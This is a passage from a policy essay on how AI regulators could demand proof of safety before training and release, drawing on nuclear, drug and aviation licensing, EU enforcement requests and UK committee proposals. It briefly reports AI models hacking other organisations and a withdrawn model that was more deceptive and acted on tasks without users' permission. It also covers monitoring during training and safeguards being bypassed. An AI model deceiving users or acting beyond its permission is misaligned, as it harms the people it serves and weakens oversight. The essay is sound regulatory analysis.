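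- A safe model fails and its users lose the remaining benefit: 95% × 10% × 0.9 = 0.086

Refusing at the start would have meant a loss of 0.95. So in this example, even a free test with a fairly quick result is worse than refusal, because the public is exposed to risk while the regulator waits.

The European Commission does have an emergency power that could reduce this exposure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures in urgent cases, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

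An order of this kind comes close to refusing a release in advance. However, the Commission can issue one only if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A developer whose evidence is merely thin could argue that neither condition is met.

### The first binding requests

The Commission began requesting information within weeks of gaining the power to do so. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions. The requests followed several incidents in which AI models hacked other organisations.

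Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the questions about safety and security and about 20 received the questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone, but that figure may be the total for both sets.

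The safety questions covered five main subjects, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relays from press reports:

- protection against cyberattacks and physical break-ins
- measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model
- the access that developers give outside evaluators
- what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations
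- monitoring of how people use a model after release

These are sensible subjects, but most concern a developer's procedures. A developer could describe excellent arrangements for outside evaluators without revealing whether they thought its model was safe. The question about recommendations is probably the most useful, because the answer should show what the evaluators asked for and whether the developer did it.

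Virkkunen also said the Commission had sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluation should work, since judging advanced models takes expertise and enough time. The guidance should make the companies' answers easier to compare, because without it one company might count a two-day trial as an outside evaluation while another counts a two-month review.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). She suggested that AI companies' warnings about their own products might be partly marketing, but said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Her remark is stricter than the law, which lets developers rely on safeguards.

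Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that on 11 October, more than six weeks after the requests went out, the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The Commission had not announced any breach, and a request does not imply one.

The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This may stretch its staff. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety when Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* appeared, before the new powers took effect. Even if all 40 had worked on the ten or so companies' safety files, each company would have had about four people assigned to it.

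### What an AI request would need

Nuclear reviewers can often settle a question by reading a calculation, but AI reviewers may have to run the model, so their requests for information would often need to ask for access to it.

Under EU rules, the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a conversation. It can ask for the same access as the developer's own employees. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity, which matters because a developer could otherwise comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests. A regulator should still request only what it needs to answer its question. An official who wants to rerun 40 hacking exercises probably needs the model without its safeguards, but not a copy of its weights.

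The regulator also has to be able to repeat the test. If a developer updates its model before answering the regulator's request, the new result may not be evidence about the original problem. The request should therefore identify a version of the model, and the developer should preserve that version with its instructions, tools and settings. Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a developer could run the exercises ten times and send only the most reassuring set. To prevent this, the developer should report how many attempts it made and supply all the results.

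The developer needs to protect its model from thieves and rivals, and the regulator needs to protect its tests from the developer. If the developer can record the regulator's prompts, it can train its next model to pass them. The European Commission can make a developer switch off logging to the extent necessary to protect an evaluation. The developer could then no longer see whether somebody was misusing the regulator's access, so the regulator would need to keep its own secure log.

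Outside experts who work for the European Commission must keep business secrets confidential and maintain security protocols. When the Commission judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. Developers must send documents through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the Commission.

The NRC writes its questions so that a member of the public can understand what is missing and why it matters. An AI regulator should not keep its questions entirely secret either. It could publish them after removing details that would help an attacker. Outsiders might then be able to help answer the questions, and developers preparing applications could learn what the regulator expects.

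Timing is harder because frontier models are soon replaced. Suppose an AI regulator gave a developer the NRC's 30 days to answer questions, then allowed the 20 business days of testing that the EU Code recommends for evaluators. Suppose it also allowed 21 days for a response to its preliminary findings, the minimum in EU proceedings that could lead to a fine. The whole exchange would take at least 79 days. If the developer released a new leading model every four months, one round of questions would take up about two-thirds of the time before the model was replaced.

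Shorter deadlines would help with simple questions, but they can't speed up some experiments. In the eight-week novice biology trial, for example, participants had to wait for cells to grow. It would be better to start earlier. A developer could agree on the main tests with the regulator before training ends, as reactor companies discuss their plans with the NRC before filing.

The regulator could also avoid asking the same question about every model. Once the NRC has approved a method for general use, its staff are supposed to check only that each plant meets the conditions of the approval, not review the method again. An AI regulator could approve a filter or a monitoring system in the same way, and ask about the next model only where it differs. It would have to enforce the conditions strictly, because a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests to one model may do much worse on its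 successor if the new model can process codes or languages that the filter cannot.

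## How the burden changes from one stage to the next

A regulator that licenses training has to decide before the model exists, with much less evidence than it will have at release. If it demanded proof that the finished model would be safe, no company could start training. It can instead ask for less proof at the start and more later, as American regulators have long done with nuclear reactors. After approval, the law may shift the burden to the regulator, which must then justify any new demand, or it may still require the company to supply more evidence.

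### Building a reactor and running it

In January 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fairly new type of reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, gave the company a provisional construction permit that August, although the Commission's safety advisers were noncommittal at best about whether the reactor would be safe to run. Three labour unions argued that the Commission had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation.

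In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the unions. To build a reactor, the company had to give reasonable assurance that one "of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk. It would have to show this for the final design before operating the reactor, and the Commission had said it would want a higher degree of assurance by then. The Court saw good reason for the distinction because reactors were changing quickly and engineers might solve some problems during construction.

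The lesser finding still required some proof. An applicant that lacked technical information had to list what was missing, explain why, and say when it would supply it. The Commission admitted that nobody had "positively established" that the reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release. It relied on reasonable assurance that research would settle the question before the reactor started. An AI developer could file a similar list before training, naming the dangerous abilities it could not yet rule out, the experiment that would test for each one, and when it would have the results.

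### The money already spent

Justice William Douglas, who dissented with Hugo Black, thought the later decision would come too late. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". The majority replied that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment, and that the company was building at its own risk. This answers the legal point, but the investment can still influence officials who never mention it.

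The Commission let the reactor start in 1963. Three years later, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident does not show that the investment had swayed anyone. In January 1984, a licensing board refused to let Commonwealth Edison operate its nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the company's quality checks. The board changed its mind that October, after further hearings on the quality of the work. Regulators can therefore refuse a nearly finished plant, and a refusal can produce better evidence, but such refusals were rare.

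Some of the momentum toward approval is legitimate. Suppose a safe model would bring $10 billion in benefits and cost $4 billion to train, and an unsafe one would do $990 billion in damage. Before training, an official using the formula for weighing the two mistakes should approve the project only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 0.6%. After training, the $4 billion is gone either way, so refusing a safe model would forfeit the full $10 billion, and the limit rises to 1%. An official who also counted the $4 billion as a loss from refusal would mistakenly accept 1.4%. A ban on considering the investment prevents the rise from 1% to 1.4%, but not the rise from 0.6% to 1%.

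AI developers may find a late refusal easier to bear than reactor companies. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had already trained. Tests had shown that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and it went ahead with tasks without asking users for permission. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model for further training. But OpenAI made this decision itself, less than a month after releasing another flagship model. A developer with nothing else to sell would probably fight a regulator's refusal much harder.

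### Four stages for an AI model

A half-built reactor cannot melt down, but a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, as the Hugging Face breach showed. A training licence therefore cannot simply be a laxer version of a release licence. The developer should have to prove fully that it can control the risks of the current stage, and make a weaker showing about the stages to come:

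| Stage | What the developer must prove now | What it must show is achievable later |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model cannot reach outside systems, and monitoring would catch an attempt | Safe use by staff |
| Internal use | Staff can detect and stop harmful actions by a model that works on company systems | Safeguards that hold against customers |
| Limited release | The safeguards hold against approved customers, and the developer can cut off access | Safeguards that hold against determined attackers |
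| General release | The model meets the whole safety requirement | Prompt correction if new evidence undermines the case |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar process, with one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before outsiders get access. During research, when the company is less sure how a model will behave, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. The model's training in safe behaviour matters more once it has wider access.

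Limited use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. Nuclear regulators planned for this kind of learning in 1961 by requiring the Lake Erie company to raise its reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

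A regulator could also divide the stages by capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability level. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore pass a dangerous level without its score showing it. The proposal also doesn't settle who would enforce the levels.

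### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has gone further on training than on the other stages. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Reinforcement learning is the phase in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

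The documentation would cover the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of its actions. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜淑情, describes the review that would follow. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company should be ready to pause every related run.

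The training team bears the burden of persuasion inside the company, because one unconvinced leader can stop the training. Of the developer policies described here, this one comes closest to a training licence, although everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. thezvi would add the board and technical staff to the list, and doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

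OpenAI had already tried something similar in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. It also adopted a default for alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

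### When the regulator has to justify a change

Once a nuclear plant has its permit, the burden partly reverses. The NRC cannot order a "backfit", meaning a new change to an approved plant or its procedures, just because it would make the plant a little safer. Under 10 CFR 50.109, which eCFR's *Backfitting* reproduces, the agency must normally show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. There are three exceptions:

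- The plant does not comply with its licence, the NRC's rules or the owner's written commitments.
- The change is necessary for adequate protection of the public.
- The NRC is defining or redefining what level of protection is adequate.

If adequate protection is at stake, the NRC must require the change. In an emergency, it can act immediately and document its reasons afterwards. *NUREG-1409*, the NRC's guide to the process, calls backfitting "an inherent part of the regulatory process", so the backfit rule is meant to restrain new demands without preventing them.

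For newer plants, this protection begins with the construction permit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to stop accepting greater standardisation as a reason to modify a certified design, which would make some changes during construction even harder to require, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Some of Douglas's momentum is therefore part of the rules, except where adequate protection is at stake.

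Suppose an AI licence requires safeguards that stop 99% of dangerous hacking requests. If a new trick for getting around them cuts the figure to 90%, the developer has broken its licence and the regulator can demand a fix without weighing the cost. If somebody invents a filter that stops 99.5%, the regulator would have to show that the improvement was worth requiring, and both results seem fair.

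The difficult case arises when someone discovers after licensing that the original test was too easy, so nobody knows the true figure. The regulator then has reason to doubt the model's safety but has not found it dangerous, and under a rule like the NRC's it might have to leave the model on sale while it investigated. An AI statute should require the developer to supply the missing evidence by a deadline or lose permission to sell the model. Licences that expire after a year or two would also help, because the developer would have to apply again and prove its case.

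### Makena's missing proof

Drug regulators sometimes approve a product before the company has finished proving that it works. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can accept a surrogate result for a drug that treats a serious condition, then require a later trial to confirm the benefit. The risk is that the later trial fails, as it did for Makena, a hormone injection intended to prevent premature birth.

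The first trial, published in 2003, enrolled 463 women who had previously given birth early. Of those who received the hormone, 36.3% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on placebo. The FDA accepted the reduction in early births as a surrogate for healthier babies and approved Makena in February 2011.

The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women and reported its main results in March 2019. This time, 11.0% of women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. Serious complications or death affected 5.6% of newborns in the Makena group and 5.0% in the placebo group. Neither difference was statistically significant.

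In October 2020, FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena's approval. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the agency held a hearing two years later. It withdrew the approval in April 2023, four years after the failed trial. The drug stayed on the market until then, although the manufacturer had never supplied the proof that the approval depended on.

The manufacturer argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, less than a quarter of them in the United States. Approval had probably contributed to this, because an American woman who could get Makena from her doctor had little reason to join a trial with a one-in-three chance of receiving a placebo.

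An AI regulator that granted a conditional licence could have the same trouble. After a model's general release, researchers might struggle to find a comparison group that had not used it or something similar, so they should run any trial that needs such a group before release. The licence should state which result, or which missed deadline, would end it. The developer could appeal, but the model would be unavailable during the appeal.

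### Changes that should reopen a safety case

A safety case can go out of date even if every statement in it was true at approval. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed linking a safety case's claims to measurements that the developer keeps updating. If a measurement crosses a set limit, the monitoring system flags the claim and everything that depends on it. They borrowed the method from self-driving cars and tried it on a safety case for hacking abilities.

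For the model that its developer considers too weak to help novice hackers, these changes should trigger a review:

| Change | Claim that may no longer hold | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets tools for running code or browsing the internet | The tests drew out its full ability | Repeat the hacking exercises with those tools |
| The developer trains it further | The licensed version and the version on sale have the same abilities | Repeat a sample of tests, and all of them if the scores rise |
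| Someone finds a way past its safeguards | The safeguards stop enough dangerous requests | Attack the repaired safeguards, including with variants of the trick |
| Criminals start using it in a new kind of attack | The tests covered the easiest routes to serious harm | Add the attack to the tests and check past use for signs of it |

The regulator cannot review every update. Under another nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, plant owners can make some changes without the regulator's prior approval, depending partly on whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Small increases can add up over a series of updates or releases, so an AI developer should compare each update with the version the regulator licensed, not with the previous update.

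The developer would usually be the first to judge whether a change was minimal. It should have to keep the test results behind that judgment, and the regulator should be able to reject the judgment. While a serious trigger is under review, the default could depend on the change. A developer can easily hold back a new tool until the tests are done, but withdrawing a model from millions of users over one reported trick might do more harm than limiting the affected feature.

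### Publishing the weights

All these corrections depend on the developer controlling the model. Once outsiders have copied the weights, the developer cannot repair, monitor or switch off their copies, even if the regulator revokes the developer's licence.

The regulator has a strong reason to demand more proof before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it runs the model on its own computers, where the regulator could still stop it. With the earlier losses of 99 for approving an unsafe model and 1 for refusing a safe one, the regulator should allow publication only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 1%. If the model instead runs on the developer's computers and the regulator could stop it after a tenth of the harm, the loss from approving an unsafe model falls to 9.9 and the limit rises to about 9%.

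A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer rely on filters, because users can remove them, or on refusals, because users can train the model to stop refusing. It has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after someone has trained it for misuse. Before publishing its gpt-oss weights in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and reported that the copy stayed below the company's "High" thresholds. This is the right kind of test, but training methods and tools will improve while the weights remain in circulation, so a safety margin that would last a year for an online service may be too small for published weights.

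Defenders of open models reply that these models bring benefits a closed service cannot. Researchers can examine the weights, hospitals can keep patient data on their own computers, and small companies can adapt a model without a larger rival's permission. Open models also reduce the concentration of power that worries critics of licensing. If a similar model is already available to download, another may add little risk.

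These benefits can change the answer. In the same example, the regulator could justify the online service's 9% limit for published weights if refusing a safe open model gave up ten times as much benefit as refusing a safe online one. That seems hard to show for most models, but the marginal risk reply can work without such large benefits. If a new model only matches weights that people already have, the added loss may be closer to 1 than to 99, which would remove most of the reason for unusually strict proof.

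In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended monitoring without restrictions for the time being, which in effect put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions. This was reasonable for models that added little to what was already available. But if a model had abilities that no downloadable model has, the same default would let its developer make an irreversible release because nobody had yet proved it dangerous.

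A developer could offer such a model as an online service first and apply to publish the weights later. In the meantime, the regulator could collect incident reports and commission outside specialists to carry out hostile training. If rivals published equally capable weights during that period, the developer could argue that publishing its own would add little risk.

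## Who judges the evidence, and who checks the judge

A burden of proof means little if the regulator cannot test what the developer says. The developer can report its favourable results, leave out the rest, and rely on the regulator not to notice. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, had full power to refuse the Boeing 737 MAX, but approved it in March 2017 without properly understanding a piece of its flight-control software. That software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

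### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. About 1,500 people did this at Boeing, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff. The rationale is sensible, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the FAA could not have hired enough people to replace them. But Boeing paid their salaries, and in an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX crashes.

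The software, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, it extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training did not. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training staff. Those staff left MCAS out of their training report because they thought it was a minor system.

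Boeing also did not tell the FAA about a worrying test result. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and Boeing judged that a response that slow could be catastrophic. The House committee found that at least four of the employees who did certification work for the FAA knew about this result and that none of them told the agency.

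Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and assign its own safety advisers to them. Those employees can speak to the FAA directly, and the law penalises managers who interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA may not delegate findings on certain critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

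These changes helped, but in February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees, for example through their pay. An AI regulator would also have trouble copying the last rule. Most of an aircraft resembles earlier aircraft, so the FAA can delegate the familiar parts and review the new ones itself. The dangerous abilities of a frontier model may all be new, which would leave little that a regulator could safely delegate.

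### Auditors whom the developer pays

Illinois relies on private auditors. Under SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, beginning on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

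The audit, however, covers only the developer's compliance with the Act and its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could therefore find that a developer had followed its safety framework even if that framework allowed it to release a dangerous model.

The state also sees less than the auditor. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft's summary. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but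 would first have to find the violation, and the redactions may hide the evidence.

Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in injury lawsuits. The certifiers would have had a reason to be lenient, because developers could choose whichever was easiest to satisfy. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would also have collected reports of auditor misconduct. This would have made bad auditors easier to identify, but it would not have given an auditor's opinion any legal force.

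An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests that these incentives matter. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent checks found that 59% did. For a random group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

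The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payments. AI audits involve far more judgment than pollution readings, which probably makes the problem worse, because a lenient judgment is harder to catch than a false number. Illinois bans paying auditors based on the audit's results, but the developer still chooses whom to hire the following year. A state could collect the same fee from the developer and pick the auditor itself.

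### Evaluators inside companies, and a body that companies fund

In his September essay, Amodei proposed giving third-party evaluators permanent access to verify developers' safety measures (Fladgate's *AI Round-Up*, 2026). Permanent access has a clear advantage over a review lasting a few weeks, because an evaluator who is there during training might learn about a late change, like the one to MCAS, before it reaches customers.

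Evaluators may come to see the company's problems as their own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every nuclear plant and moves them after several years, partly to prevent this. Those inspectors also work for an agency that can shut the plant down. An AI company that invites evaluators in can ignore their advice or end their access unless a contract or statute prevents it.

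Elon Musk suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. They have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but they might be too keen, since a company gains when a rival's release is delayed. Each company would also have to show its unreleased models to its competitors. Cooperation between laboratories raises antitrust problems as well. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules.

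In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the laboratories would fund and the US government would back. According to the South African news site TechCentral, independent technical experts would hold most of the board's seats. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan in some form.

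Hassabis's proposal is modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can review its decisions. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that under a voluntary scheme "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". This is a fair criticism of the first phase. The later phase would be close to a licence, which raises a legal problem. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, because a private body probably cannot exercise that much government power without supervision. An AI standards body that wanted to keep a model off the market might likewise need an agency to review the refusal first.

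The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who sees the model? | Who can refuse release? | What if the developer and the evaluator disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulator with licensing powers | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The regulator and any experts it appoints | The regulator | The regulator decides, and the developer can appeal |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The auditor, if it reasonably needs to | Nobody | The auditor reports its view, and the Attorney General can seek fines for violations |
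| California SB 813 | The developer | The private certifier | Nobody, though the certifier can withhold a certificate | The developer goes without legal protection or tries another certifier |
| California AB 1405 | The company under audit | The auditor, as far as the company agrees | Nobody | The company decides what to do |
| Voluntary evaluators inside companies | Depends on the agreement | The evaluators, continuously | Only the developer | The developer decides |
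| Hassabis's standards body | The laboratories | The body's testers | Nobody at first, the body later | The developer decides at first; later, a model that fails stays out of the US market |

In most rows, the developer can overrule the evaluator. Anthropic's draft bill is a partial exception, because an evaluator's warning could lead the Commerce Department to ask a judge to block a model.

### The Commons committee's answer

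Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has an unusually good reputation as an evaluator but no regulatory power. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the Commons business committee in October 2026 that it does not certify, approve or reject models, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reported. He acknowledged that AISI could not stop a company from releasing a model the institute considered dangerous.

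The committee asked the companies what they would do if AISI or the security services raised the alarm. OpenAI's representative said it would investigate immediately and could halt training or deployment if it controlled the model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. These promises are welcome, but they put the burden of persuasion on AISI and let the company judge the evidence. Both representatives also warned that they could not always switch off a model that another company hosted.

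The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, the report found that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them. Two companies could therefore get the same test result and reach opposite decisions without breaking a rule. *Guardrails for growth* also warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a public assessment differs from a company's own.

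The committee would divide the work in three:

- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept.
- AISI would supply the technical evidence.
- A new regulator would enforce the limits. It could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training, prohibit deployment and suspend services.

Having ministers set the limit is better than letting each company choose its own, as the EU's Code of Practice does, because the public can vote out a minister who accepts too much risk. But it may be hard to keep setting the limit separate from testing against it. If ministers set a limit in vague terms, AISI's experts will in practice decide what it means when they design the tests. And if the new regulator has few experts of its own, it will have to accept whatever AISI tells it.

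The committee could have avoided that problem by making AISI the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposed this because regulatory duties would threaten AISI's status as a trusted technical body. That argument is strong while companies share their models voluntarily, since they may be less open with a body that can punish them, but it would be weaker once a regulator could demand access. Even then, separation would mean that the people who ran the tests did not also decide how much risk is acceptable. The regulator should still see the raw results as well as AISI's summary, because information can fail to pass between teams, as happened at the FAA when one team's knowledge of MCAS did not reach the others.

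Governments normally reply to a select committee's report within two months, which made this reply due in January 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted international agreement that independent experts could check how developers manage risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also offered AISI's help with independent evaluations and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. None of this commits the government to a regulator that can refuse a release.

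Australia may get access in a different way. A parliamentary committee recommended that companies give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to new models as a condition of training frontier models there, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. This would give the government some leverage, but only over companies that want to train in Australia.

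### Staff and access at the public institutes

AISI's access to models has improved without a law. *MPs on AI* (Rowe) reports that in 2024 AISI could not get some developers' models to test before release. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, Narayan told Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Westminster Brief reports that in 2026 a minister said AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos. The number of models tested does not show how long AISI had with each one or what it was allowed to examine. A company that disliked AISI's findings could also offer less access next time.

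Its American counterpart, CAISI, also works through voluntary agreements, and its leadership has been less stable. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A new law could give CAISI the right to see every frontier model without giving it enough people to examine them.

Those people are hard to hire because developers compete for them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. A regulator can borrow staff from developers or hire them later in their careers, but then it needs rules about shares they still own and jobs they hope to return to.

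Several British regulators have also complained about resources, telling a parliamentary inquiry that a lack of money and staff limited them more than a lack of legal powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which ran the inquiry, later concluded in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that regulators also lack the power to test AI systems before release or block their release. Both can be true, since a regulator needs testers to avoid relying on the developer's word and legal powers to avoid relying on persuasion.

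### What a court would check

A developer that was refused a license could challenge the decision in court. American judges reviewing an agency's decision usually ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its decision rationally. They would not normally decide whether the model was safe, so a judge who would have approved it might still uphold the refusal.

The Supreme Court gave agencies especially wide latitude on scientific predictions in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983). When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered the environmental effects of new plants, it assumed that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release no radioactivity, though nobody had yet built such a facility. The Commission acknowledged the uncertainty but thought it too small to change the decision on any single plant. The Court upheld the assumption, saying that judges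 should generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

Courts would probably treat predictions about frontier models similarly. This would protect a cautious regulator from a developer's lawsuit, but it would also protect a lenient one. The assumption in *Baltimore Gas* favoured the nuclear industry, and environmentalists lost the case.

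Judges defer less to agencies on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Courts must now interpret the law themselves, although Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion to define a term.

Suppose a statute requires a licence to "deploy" a frontier model, and a regulator refuses to let a developer's staff use a model because it did too well on hacking exercises. A court would probably defer to the regulator on whether the exercises resemble a real attack, but it would decide for itself whether "deploy" covers internal use. If the term does not cover internal use, the regulator's evidence would be irrelevant. Legislators who want experts to settle such questions should say so in the statute.

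### Why the reasons have to be in writing

Courts defer to an agency only if it has explained its decision. Eighteen days after *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court ruled against the federal highway safety agency in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts because it doubted that the seatbelts would work, but it had not explained why it could not require airbags alone. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court judges a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so the agency's lawyers cannot supply better ones later.

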